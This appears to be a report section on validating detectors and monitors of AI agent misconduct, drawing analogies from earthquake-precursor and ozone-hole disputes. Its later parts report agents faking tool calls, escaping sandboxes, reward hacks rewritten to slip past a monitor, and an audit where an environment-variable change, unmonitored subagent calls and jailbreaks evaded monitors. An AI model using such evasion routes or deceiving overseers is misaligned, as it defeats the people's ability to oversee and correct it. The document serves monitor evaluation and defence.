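The steps below roughly follow the order in which critics of the Loma Prieta earthquake precursor compared magnetic records from Corralitos with those from Kakioka and Fresno. The same steps suit AI records.

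The validator first aligns the two series by putting them on one clock, dividing them into the same intervals and marking the gaps in each. A scheduled restart that appears in both logs can reveal a clock error. Trying many time offsets and keeping the one with the best match makes a chance match more likely.

Next, the validator removes shared cycles. Two unrelated series will correlate if both follow the working week. If the same weekly cycle accounts for half the variance of each, their correlation will be 0.5 even if the rest of their variation is independent. Subtracting the usual value for each hour of the week removes the cycle. The usual values should come from a period outside the suspected signal, or the subtraction will remove part of the signal too.

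The validator then calculates the correlation in a moving window and looks for when it changes. If the series move together before, during and after the signal, they probably share its cause. If they stop moving together when the signal begins, something has changed in only one of them, which could be the behaviour or how the system measures it. A single high correlation is weak evidence, because with 14 independent daily readings, two unrelated series give a correlation beyond ±0.53 about 5% of the time, and more often if each day's reading resembles the one before.

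Finally, the validator compares the sizes of the changes, which the correlation ignores.

### The same rise in two deployments

Suppose one judge scores a coding agent and a customer-service agent, each with 10,000 sessions a week. In the first week of June, the share of flagged sessions rises from 2.0% to 3.0% for the coding agent and from 1.6% to 2.4% for the service agent. The factors are

3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5 and 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5.

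Dividing one factor by the other gives 1, so the coding agent shows no rise beyond the one it shares with the service agent.

Comparing percentage points instead can mislead, because a stricter judge does not add the same number of points to every rate. The coding agent's rate rose by 1.0 point and the service agent's by 0.8, and the 0.2-point gap could be mistaken for 20 extra suspicious sessions a week. If scores follow a normal distribution, lowering the threshold enough to raise a 2.0% rate to 3.0% would raise a 1.6% rate to about 2.4%, which matches the increases seen here. Other faults do add a nearly constant amount. If the parser failed on 1% of sessions and counted every failure as suspicious, the rates would rise to about 3.0% and 2.6%.

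The equal factors do not rule out a smaller problem with the coding agent. With this many sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two factors is about 0.76 to 1.31, so the coding agent could have a real increase of up to 31% on top of the shared rise.

A common factor of 1.5 suggests that the cause is the judge or something else both deployments share, such as a new model version, a different log format or a news story that prompts users to test the agents. To find out which, the validator uses the current judge to rescore coding sessions from before June.

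| Old sessions flagged by the current judge | Factor due to the judge | Factor left to explain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | The judge accounts for the whole rise |
| 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.25 | The judge and something else both contributed |
| 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | The judge has not changed, so the cause lies elsewhere |

Sending artificial sessions through the whole pipeline can reveal a new fault in the log collector. Rescoring old sessions would miss the fault, because they reached storage before it began.

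A shared cause may also be dangerous. If both agents switched to a new model in June and the current judge still flags 2.0% of the old sessions, the new model may well be behaving worse in both deployments.

### Guam and Kakioka

Data from Kakioka, the Japanese observatory used in the Loma Prieta re-analysis, also helped to explain a claimed earthquake precursor on Guam. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck the island on 8 August 1993. In 1996, Hayakawa and colleagues reported that the ratio of vertical to horizontal magnetic variation at a station 67 km from the epicentre had risen from about 0.03 in April to 0.07 by the day of the earthquake.

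Thomas, Love and colleagues (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1993 Guam earthquake*, calculated the same ratio at Kakioka, 2,626 km away. The two ratios rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93 before the earthquake and 0.94 after it. A simple formula converted one into the other:

Guam = 0.26 × Kakioka + 0.06.

The difference between the formula and the Guam readings was essentially flat, with a typical size of 0.038, while the Guam ratio changed by about 0.2 over the year. The researchers concluded that the rise was part of normal global magnetic activity.

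Comparison with the Kakioka data did not explain every oddity in the Guam data. Another paper had attributed spikes and jumps on 27 July to electric currents in the stressed crust. Thomas and colleagues found similar spikes on 9 June and 11 November. A staff member at the Guam observatory had kept daily notes of such episodes, and understood them to come from currents that the US Air Force applied to nearby pipelines to prevent corrosion.

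The two precursor papers also gave different ratios before the earthquake, 0.03 to 0.07 in one and 0.20 to 0.70 in the other, although they used data from the same station and almost the same method. An AI operator can check for this kind of error by asking a second team to recalculate the scores from the original telemetry with its own code.

### A two-hour rise in GPS records

A claim about GPS data is harder to settle, because the comparison data may contain part of the signal. In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that GPS stations had, on average, begun to move about two hours before large earthquakes. They took this as a sign that faults slip slowly, then faster, before they break. The movement was too small to see before a single earthquake, so they combined 3,026 station records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

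Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, describe the method and reply to their critics. For each earthquake i and station j, they calculated g_ij, the displacement the station should show if the fault began to slip at the point where the earthquake later started. Every five minutes, they compared this with the measured displacement u_ij and added up the results:

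S(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ u_ij(t) · g_ij / σ_ij².

The dot product is positive when a station moves in the expected direction and zero when it moves at right angles to that direction. Dividing by σ_ij², the square of the station's noise level, gives noisy stations less weight. After S was smoothed over 1 hour 50 minutes, its final value was 1.82 times the highest value in the previous 46 hours.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon challenged the result with an analysis that had not been peer reviewed. They repeated the calculation with the published data, then removed common-mode noise, and the rise disappeared (Owen, 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*). Common-mode noise is error that makes all the stations in a region appear to move together. It can arise when the software uses a slightly wrong orbit for a satellite or a wrong estimate of how much the atmosphere delays the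 satellite's signal. In a follow-up on 26 July 2023, Bradley and Hubbard reported that they could generate the same "signal" from the noise at distant stations alone.

A few earthquakes dominated the total, so such errors were much less likely to cancel out across earthquakes and networks than Bletery and Nocquet had expected. The 2010 Baja California earthquake alone had almost 20% of the weight, and three from the 2011 Tohoku sequence in Japan had another 25%. A standard formula for the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where w is each earthquake's share of the weight, gives about 12 instead of 90. The signal weakened greatly when the researchers left out the three most heavily weighted earthquakes, but these were also the best recorded, so a real signal would have weakened too.

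### When the filter removes the signal

In their reply, Bletery and Nocquet repeated the critics' test on the 31 earthquakes that had at least ten stations more than 200 km away. They averaged the records from these distant stations and subtracted the average from every station's record. The rise disappeared, as it had in the critics' test. A similar rise appeared when they used the average alone in place of the station records.

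They then checked whether the filter could remove a real signal by planting an artificial slip signal in noise recorded a day before the earthquakes. The filter erased it. One possible reason is that distant stations also move slightly when a fault slips, and there are many of them. Stations beyond 200 km contributed almost 30% of the total weight. A signal that disappears after filtering could therefore still be real.

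The reply acknowledges a weakness in the defence, which is that the result depended heavily on the period the noise came from. With noise from other periods, the filter usually made the planted signal easier to see. The test shows that the filter can erase a real precursor, but gives little reason to think it did so here.

One way to reduce this risk is to take the reference from places the signal should not reach. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024) examined a slow slip event in northern Chile and found that the movement shared by the stations changed at the same time as the slip. A station to the east, in Argentina, might have picked up the slip itself, so the researchers estimated the shared movement again using only stations far to the north and south. They concluded that leaving the shared movement in the data would have exaggerated the slip.

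An AI operator could make the same mistake by subtracting the average flag rate of all deployments from each deployment's rate. Suppose 12 of 20 equally large deployments adopt a new model and their flag rates rise by one percentage point, while the other eight stay level. The average rises by 0.6 points, so subtracting it hides 60% of the real change. The operator should instead subtract the average of only the eight deployments that still use the old model.

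### How likely was the rise by chance?

Bletery and Nocquet put the likelihood that common-mode noise produced the signal at well below 1%. Their tests gave a wider range of results.

| Test | Measure | Chance of a result at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 random times without the earthquakes | Size of the final rise | 0.3% |
| Same random times | Number of consecutive increases at the end | 0.8% |
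| Same random times | Both | 0.03% |
| 100,000 simulated noise series | Size of the final rise | 0.2% |
| Expected movements shuffled among stations | Size of the final rise | 6.5% |
| Same shuffle, without the main Tohoku earthquake | Size of the final rise | 8% |

The shuffle is the most direct test for common-mode noise. If an error moves all the stations together, it should matter little which station is assigned which expected movement. The correct arrangement did better than most, but 6.5% of the shuffled ones matched it, so it would fail the usual 5% test. The typical shuffled arrangement also produced a final value 1.23 times the earlier maximum. Bletery and Nocquet accept that common-mode noise may explain a significant part of the signal, but consider it unlikely to explain all of it.

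The 0.03% figure is less impressive than it looks because it requires both measures to be extreme, and the researchers say in their reply that one of them, the number of consecutive increases, is probably not the most relevant statistic. That number fell drastically when they added recent earthquakes. They also describe the smoothing window of 1 hour 50 minutes as arbitrary.

The paper's best evidence that the signal is real is that it was strongest at the earthquakes' true locations and close to their true direction of slip. There is no obvious reason for noise to produce either pattern. But these tests use the same two hours of data as the original claim. If noise matched the expected movements by chance, changing the assumed location or slip direction would also weaken the match, so the tests are not independent confirmations.

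New earthquakes are more informative. An update brought the total to 109 earthquakes and 5,015 station records, and the final value rose from 1.82 to 2.1 times the earlier maximum. The added earthquakes had about 37% of the weight. The increase supports the signal, but the update pooled the new earthquakes with the original data and did not test them separately. It also did not remove common-mode noise.

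A different type of instrument offers a more independent check. Bletery and Nocquet cite a 2024 study by Hirose and colleagues, who applied the same stacking method to records of ground tilt before the main Tohoku earthquake. Hirose and colleagues found no evidence of slow slip, and calculated that any slip must have been smaller than the equivalent of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake. The average GPS signal corresponds to about magnitude 6.3, so the tilt records could have missed slip of that size. Bletery and Nocquet reach no conclusion about Tohoku. They had earlier suggested that an oscillation in the Tohoku GPS data might have been a precursor, but now think it probably came from noise.

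### An artefact that passed the noise filter

Removing common-mode noise does not remove every processing fault. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the stacking method to data from 24 stations near the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, in February 2023. They saw a strong acceleration before the earthquake, with a final value 3.67 times the earlier maximum. The acceleration remained after they removed common-mode noise and was strongest at the point where the earthquake began. None of 192 "fake earthquakes" at other times produced a comparable rise.

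The acceleration came from the way the software handled midnight. It had processed each day's data separately, using satellite orbit and clock estimates that did not match up smoothly between days, and the researchers had joined the results end to end. Two heavily weighted stations appeared to jump at the join, one of them by about 3 cm. The earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC, so most of the final smoothing window lay just after the jump. When the researchers processed the 48 hours as one continuous series, the acceleration disappeared, whether or not they removed common-mode noise.

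The fake earthquakes were a poor control for this artefact because they occurred at all hours, so only about one in six would have fallen in the four hours after midnight. Controls at 01:17 on other nights would have been a stricter test. An AI monitor that recalculates its baseline at midnight could have a similar problem. If so, the validator should choose control windows that start at the same time of day as the incident windows.

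This result concerns one earthquake and does not disprove the average signal. If earthquakes occur evenly through the day, about nine of the 109 in the updated set would have struck within two hours after midnight UTC. Their effect on the total depends on their weights and the size of the jumps. A more convincing test would be to process all the records continuously and then remove common-mode noise with suitable reference stations. For now, the GPS evidence is too fragile to establish a precursor, though it does not exclude a weak one.

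### Ozone readings and a misleading ground station

Comparison data can also lead people to doubt a real signal. The ozone layer over Antarctica thins severely each spring. Farman and colleagues brought this "ozone hole" to wide attention in May 1985. According to a popular story, NASA would have discovered it first if its software had not suppressed the unusually low satellite readings. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), a letter in a statisticians' bulletin, retells the story.

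The NASA scientists Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters have described the events differently, and RealClimate (2017), a climate-science website, draws on their statements. NASA's ozone team began processing the data for October 1983 in August 1984. The software flagged far more low readings than usual, and the team investigated. They first suspected the sensor, as happens in most such cases. The natural check was to compare the satellite readings with those from ground instruments, and the only Antarctic ground readings publicly available in real time came from the South Pole.

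The ground station's readings were about 300 Dobson units (a 3 mm layer of pure ozone at sea-level pressure and 0°C). They cast doubt on the satellite because they were much higher than its flagged values, but the ground station was reportedly wrong. The British Antarctic Survey had its own measurements, which were not public. Bhartia (2018) describes the satellite data's role before and after the British announcement. These recollections come from members of the team that missed the discovery, so they call for some caution, but they offer a more instructive explanation than careless deletion.

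The ground station met one condition for independence, because it did not share the satellite's instrument. It could still be wrong, and when two independent sources disagree, their disagreement alone is not enough to tell which one is wrong. The satellite's calibration made this harder to decide because it included no example of an atmosphere with very little ozone. An operator would have similar doubts about a judge model that had never scored a severe case of misconduct.

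How much a quiet comparison source should count against an alarm depends on how often that source misses real events. Suppose a validator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an alarm is real. A firewall log would show matching activity in 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. If the log shows nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 8%.

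If the log covers only half of the network and would therefore show just 40% of real cases, finding no trace in it still leaves a 21% chance that the case is real, which may be high enough to justify keeping the agent paused. The validator can estimate these rates by checking how many past incidents left a trace in the log.

When the sources conflict, the operator should keep the flagged records, leave the alarm open and look for a third source. NASA's team could not obtain the British measurements, but an AI operator can often arrange access to independent data in advance. For example, a cloud provider could agree to keep its own network records for as long as the operator keeps the agent's logs.

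## Testing with planted incidents and live traffic

Archive reviews and independent data can expose a false precursor, but they reveal little about how many incidents a detector misses when the archive contains only three or four incidents. Operators can measure the two kinds of error separately by staging incidents to see how many the detector misses and running it on live traffic to count false alarms. Staged incidents alone cannot show precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because the operator decides how many incidents there are.

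Most of the tests below involved AI systems. The tests from time-series research, network traffic, code review and computer security apply to AI incident detectors only by analogy. The worked examples are invented.

### Replayed, simulated and planted incidents

An operator can replay a real incident by sending its stored records through the detector. In a simulated incident, a model has an opportunity to misbehave in a mock environment and chooses its own actions. A planted case is a session that staff script and insert into live traffic.

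| Test | What makes it realistic | Why it may be too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed incident | A real agent did real damage | Developers may have tuned the detector on it |
| Simulated incident | The model decides what to do | The setting may contain obvious cues |
| Planted case | It passes through the live pipeline | Scripted misconduct may be cruder than the real kind |

A replay can only use an incident that somebody noticed, which tends to exclude the subtlest ones. The records may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Agents had also learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands and results did not match their actions in roughly 7% of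 the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

Running the agent again in the same environment is a different test and may not reproduce the incident. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that language models are partly random, so an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time without any change to the system. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox in 3 of 20 reruns. The three escapes test whether the detector warns in time. The other 17 runs are controls for measuring how often the detector raises an alarm when an agent starts in the same way but stays inside.

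Planted cases often contain accidental clues that they are planted, such as a test account or a file called "secret_weights". The operator can check for such clues by training a simple classifier on features unrelated to misconduct, such as session length and account age. If the classifier can separate planted sessions from real ones, the detector may be able to do the same.

Each planted case also needs a harmless version. For example, an agent deletes a folder without permission in one session, and in the other the user has approved the deletion. A detector that flags both is reacting to deletions in general. Operators can also plant harmless faults, such as a tool that stops responding, although Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely support this.

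Some staged tests are harder than real use. Anthropic found that its training monitor reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks. It then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the severity threshold. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic considered this condition unrealistically adversarial. The operator should publish results for each level of difficulty, because an average would depend on how many easy cases the staff wrote.

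To test early warning, a planted case must include the steps that lead up to the incident. The operator decides beforehand the last step at which an alarm would be useful, and counts any later alarm as late.

### When staged deception is only role-play

A session in which an agent leaves its sandbox is fairly easy to label, but one in which a model deceives its overseer is much harder because the label depends on what the model believed and intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

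Apparent deception may be a trained reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this reflex might miss a model that plans a deception, and vice versa.

Models may also treat the scenario as fiction. One prompt in MASK, an honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it wrote the scene like a story, including descriptions of its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of the person who had written such prompts, it often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

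The researchers think a prompt can also change what the model believes. When they told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it usually kept to that identity even if they tried to talk it out of the role. If it did believe this, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Labels based on the model's written reasoning identify deception only when the model writes that it intends to deceive. A detector that searches for such statements will therefore score well on the test but may miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

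Others have found similar weaknesses in staged tests. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants judged transcripts of simple instructed deception too easy, or too unlike realistic deception, to be informative. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, notes that a judge could often fact-check the lies without understanding the model's goals.

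Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones, though they do not claim that such detectors will fail. They recommend changing details of the scenario to see whether the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the listener. An incident detector can avoid part of the problem by predicting actions, such as disabling a log, whatever the motive.

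### Why random splits leak the future

Real incidents can also be used for testing, provided the detector has not already learned from them. If one break-in involved 500 sessions, a random split that puts 80% of the archive in the training set will put about 400 of them there and leave about 100 for the test. The detector can then recognise the test sessions by the name of the attacked server, so its measured recall will be much higher than its recall on a new incident. A random split also lets the detector train on sessions from July before it is tested on predicting an incident in June.

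A time-ordered split uses the oldest records to train the detector, later ones to set its threshold and the newest to test it. For example, the training data might cover January to April, the threshold-setting data May and June, and the test data August to October. Leaving out July keeps a single incident from appearing in both the threshold-setting and test data.

A detector's labels must include only incidents that were known when it was frozen. OpenAI did not discover the Medicare incident of 18 June until August, so a detector frozen on 30 June must treat 18 June as a day without an incident.

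*The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) shows by analogy how performance on old data can mislead. It tested five classifiers of encrypted web traffic that had been trained only on traffic without post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. As the share of test traffic with the newer encryption rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, accuracy generally fell, and no classifier kept its original level throughout. Performance on a mixture did not always lie between the results at the two extremes, so operators whose customers use two model versions should test their detector on the actual mixture.

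Kramár and colleagues split their data by type of traffic instead of date. They took ordinary training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another. They set the thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probes on coding prompts. This design tests whether a threshold works on unfamiliar traffic, but a time-ordered test is still needed to show how the detector performs under unanticipated changes.

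A time-ordered split may leave only one incident in the newest part of the archive, which is used for testing. To test on more incidents, the operator can move the boundary forward month by month and test each new version of the detector on the following period. If the detector changes at each step, the result applies to the updating procedure as a whole, not to any single version.

### Benchmarks with trivial or mislabelled anomalies

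In 2021, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that popular benchmarks for time-series anomaly detection had created an illusion of progress. Many anomalies were so obvious that a single line of code could find them. Some labels were wrong, so a detector could lose points for a correct answer. Some series contained an unrealistically high share of anomalies, or had them near the end because recording stopped when a machine broke.

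If staff save records to an AI archive up to each incident and then stop, every incident will fall at the end of its file. A detector could then score well by reacting to the end of the file.

Wu and Keogh released a replacement collection of 250 series, each with one anomaly. This makes scoring simpler, but it also means a detector can be designed to pick the most unusual point in each series. That approach doesn't suit live traffic, because an operator doesn't know whether it contains any anomalies. In 2024, Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos released TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 series that they had screened for faulty labels. Better labels make comparisons between detectors fairer, but neither collection was built to test monitors of AI agents.

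Operators can check whether their planted cases are too easy to detect by trying simple rules on them, such as flagging the longest sessions or any that mention "sandbox". If one of these rules finds nine of ten cases, finding all ten is very weak evidence that a detector works well.

### False alarms on chat and on agent work

Published false-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless traffic the researchers chose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception from a Llama model's activations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across their test sets. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

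That threshold might produce far more alarms on agent sessions, which contain many error messages and discussions of permissions. The deceptive examples were also staged. One setting, which other researchers have also used, casts the model as a trading bot that can act on inside information and then lie to its manager. Smith and colleagues question whether the model believes the scenario or is playing its assigned role.

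In their tests of cyberattack detectors, Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms separately on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless questions about computer security.

| Detector | Short coding prompts | Long coding prompts | Security questions | Multi-turn security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
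| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |

A company whose agents test software for security flaws should expect rates closer to those on the right. The rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests that the test included only 61 such conversations. If so, the probe's 11.5% rate means seven false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

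Specialised questions also caused false positives in an earlier system that screened for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder science test. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

Rates on production traffic are much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a silent run, compared with 0.38% reported for its predecessor. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be below 0.05%, but it cannot be much above that because nearly all traffic is harmless. The figure does not measure misses, and part of the drop from 0.38% could come from differences in the traffic.

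Results from agents are less encouraging. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on trajectories from Gemini agents under pressure to deceive. The probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the trajectories. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad trajectories when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

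Those false-positive rates are per turn, whereas the detection rates are per trajectory. If one flagged turn flags the whole session and errors are independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag 64% of harmless 50-turn sessions. Errors within a session are probably correlated, so the true share would be lower, but an operator needs to measure it directly.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, shows why judge models raise false alarms on agent work. A check of 100 first-pass records found two recurring mistakes. The model flagged behaviour as improper although the developer had not objected, and it attributed failures to agents when the log omitted relevant files or tool calls. After a second model reviewed the findings, people judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be correct (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%).

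Researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, also added a sceptical second model to reduce false positives in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, their study of 8,600 sessions. In the public part of the data, they found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. Omissions, such as an agent's failure to start a required review, were harder to detect because the judge had to check the whole transcript. Neither study measured whether such behaviour predicts a later incident.

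### A silent trial on live traffic

In a silent trial, the detector scores live traffic but cannot interrupt agents or alert their users. This keeps the detector's successful interventions from looking like false alarms. The operator's existing safeguards stay on, and the trial's records include their interventions.

Before the trial starts, the operator freezes the detector and its written specification, as for an archive review, and sets the end date. Stopping when the results look good can hide a high false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur at random about once every 30 days, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 30 days. A team free to stop at any time might end the trial then and report no false alarms. In a trial fixed at 90 days, the chance of seeing none is only 5%.

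The software writes each alarm to a log before anyone knows the outcome, with the time, score, session identifier and detector version. Staff cannot edit this log. If the detector crashes, the log records the gap, and the operator doesn't count those hours as alarm-free.

Reviewers receive the alarms mixed with unflagged sessions in random order. They don't see the scores or know what share of the sessions raised an alarm. Some of the unflagged sessions should resemble the alarms in length, task and customer, because a reviewer could otherwise guess that every long security session was flagged. The operator also includes a second group, drawn at random from all unflagged traffic, to estimate how many incidents the detector missed. The operator can hide planted cases in both groups to check whether the reviewers recognise misconduct.

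Two people should judge each session independently and record their answers before discussing disagreements. For a warning detector, they should first see only the records up to the time of the alarm, or up to a matching time in an unflagged session. Someone else should compare the alarms with the incident list after the last warning window has closed. That list must stay open long enough to include incidents discovered late.

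A silent trial can raise an ethical problem if the detector finds an agent about to cause serious harm. One person outside the review team can check the most severe alarms as they arrive and stop the agent if necessary. If that person stops the agent, the operator marks the outcome as unknown.

### What small samples can show

If a detector has recall r and the planted cases are independent, it will find all n of them with probability rⁿ. The lower 95% confidence limit is the value of r at which that probability falls to 5%:

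r = 0.05^(1/n).

| Planted cases, all found | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Detecting ten out of ten planted incidents shows only that recall is above about 74% for similar incidents, at 95% confidence. Establishing 90% recall at the same confidence takes 29 planted incidents if the detector misses none, or 46 if it misses one.

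The 3/n rule given earlier for harmless sessions also applies to days, so 90 independent days without a false alarm are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one false alarm every 30 days.

Related cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose staff write ten scenarios and make ten versions of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 cases contain about as much information as

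100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18

independent ones. Finding all 100 would then show recall above about 85% rather than 97%. Real sessions can be just as concentrated. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, possibly because that user had written explicit rules for code review.

Misses are particularly hard to estimate from live traffic. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 100,000 sessions in a trial, and reviewers confirm misconduct in 60 of them. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the unflagged sessions and find one more case. Scaling up gives about 100 missed sessions and a recall of 60/160, or 38%. But with only one case found in 1,000 sessions, the 95% interval for missed sessions runs from about 3 to 555, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 96%.

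*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code-review comments, had a milder version of this problem. Its sample of comments on agents' code contained one miss in small repositories, five in medium ones and three in large ones. To find about 30 misses in each group, reviewers would have had to check about 1,500, 294 and 989 unflagged comments respectively. If only one unflagged agent session in 10,000 were bad, finding 30 would take about 300,000 reviews.

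Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more of the sessions just below the threshold. The operator then has to weight each sampled session by the number of sessions it represents. The extra reading makes the estimate of misses more precise near the threshold, but it cannot rule out serious misconduct among sessions with very low scores.

### Setting a threshold from capacity and cost

If staff can review 200 alarms a day, as in the earlier example, the operator could set the threshold at the score that would have produced 200 alarms on a typical day. Setting it slightly higher is sensible, because a busy day might produce 300. Reviewer fatigue also matters. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where many alerts are false.

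Capacity determines how many alarms people can review, but not how many are worth reviewing. Suppose a review costs c, an incident costs L, and a review of a true precursor prevents the incident with probability q. A review is worthwhile if the chance p that the session is a precursor satisfies

p > c / (qL).

If a review costs $10, an incident costs $100,000 and catching a precursor gives a 50% chance of preventing the incident, the break-even point is one precursor in 5,000 reviews, or 0.02%. If one in 500 of the lowest-scoring alarms is a real precursor, the operator has a good case for hiring more reviewers. The threshold should vary between agents because their costs differ. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that checks loan applications, and recommend monitoring the second more intensively.

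Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative importance they give to individual errors depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, harmless prompts are so much more common that the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms, even though the weight for false alarms is ten times larger.

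False alarms on harmless security questions had a weight of only 2. The data used to set the threshold contained no such questions, so the weight affected the final test score but not the threshold. An operator who cares about a particular group of users needs to include examples from that group in that data.

### Suppressing a known artefact

The best response to a measurement fault is to repair it, but if that will take time, the operator may have to suppress the false alarms it causes. Suppose version 4.2 of a log collector records every retry twice on one group of servers. A narrow rule would ignore the second copy of an event when the collector version, server group and event identifier all match. It would then recalculate the score, so a session with many genuine retries could still raise an alarm.

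Ignoring every retry alarm from those servers would be simpler but much riskier. If the servers handled 8% of precursors, a detector with 90% recall elsewhere could catch at most 83% overall.

The suppression rule needs an owner and an expiry date, such as 14 days after it begins. When it expires, alarms return unless someone shows that the fault is still present. The software should log each suppressed alarm, and reviewers should read a random sample. A sudden rise in suppressed alarms could mean that the fault has spread or that real misconduct now matches the rule.

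Before the rule takes effect, the operator should run planted cases from the affected servers through the detector, both with and without the rule. Some cases should combine the fault with real misconduct. The detector would have to flag at least 29 cases and miss none to show that recall stays above 90% on traffic from those servers.

Filters can remove real attacks along with false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models that reviewed computer-security alerts. In one group of systems, recall was 53% before the language model's review and between 30% and 41% after it, so the model had discarded roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the attacks already found. In one test, the paper's recommended system kept every attack that its earlier stages had detected and reduced false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day, although those stages had found only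 67% of the attacks.

### Outside checks of monitor coverage and accuracy

Developers who choose the test cases, set the threshold and judge the alarms can overlook the same weakness at each step. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its own safety staff. For monitoring, they recommend checking coverage, accuracy and how alerts are handled.

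To test coverage, evaluators would send agent activity through the live pipeline and check whether the monitor receives it. They would examine the rules that exempt some traffic or assign it to weaker monitors, and test whether agents can avoid monitoring by changing how their traffic is labelled. To test accuracy, they would try to fool the monitors, reread samples of flagged sessions and verify the company's published detection and false-positive rates. They would trace alerts through the later filters to see which ones the filters discard and how quickly a person reviews the rest.

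METR tried part of this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitors. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made agent traffic appear to come from another source and greatly reduced the chance that it would be monitored. A bug left calls to subagents (agents that other agents start) unmonitored. Basic jailbreaks, instructions written to get round a model's safeguards, worked reliably against the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the attack.

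These findings show that an outsider can discover serious faults quickly, but the exercise did not estimate how often the monitors miss ordinary misconduct. In its account, METR also does not mention any test of how staff handled alerts. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes updates the filters in its monitoring pipeline without measuring the effect on recall.

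The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI had a different purpose, but it shows how much work a review can involve. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site and stayed for six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The investigators could not query the model involved, and much of the analysis depended on AI agents that were often unreliable.

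METR's estimate of monitoring coverage at OpenAI, described earlier, partly answers the coverage question for that company. But an overall percentage can hide a dangerous gap, such as the lack of monitoring on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators therefore need a separate coverage figure for each kind of high-risk work.

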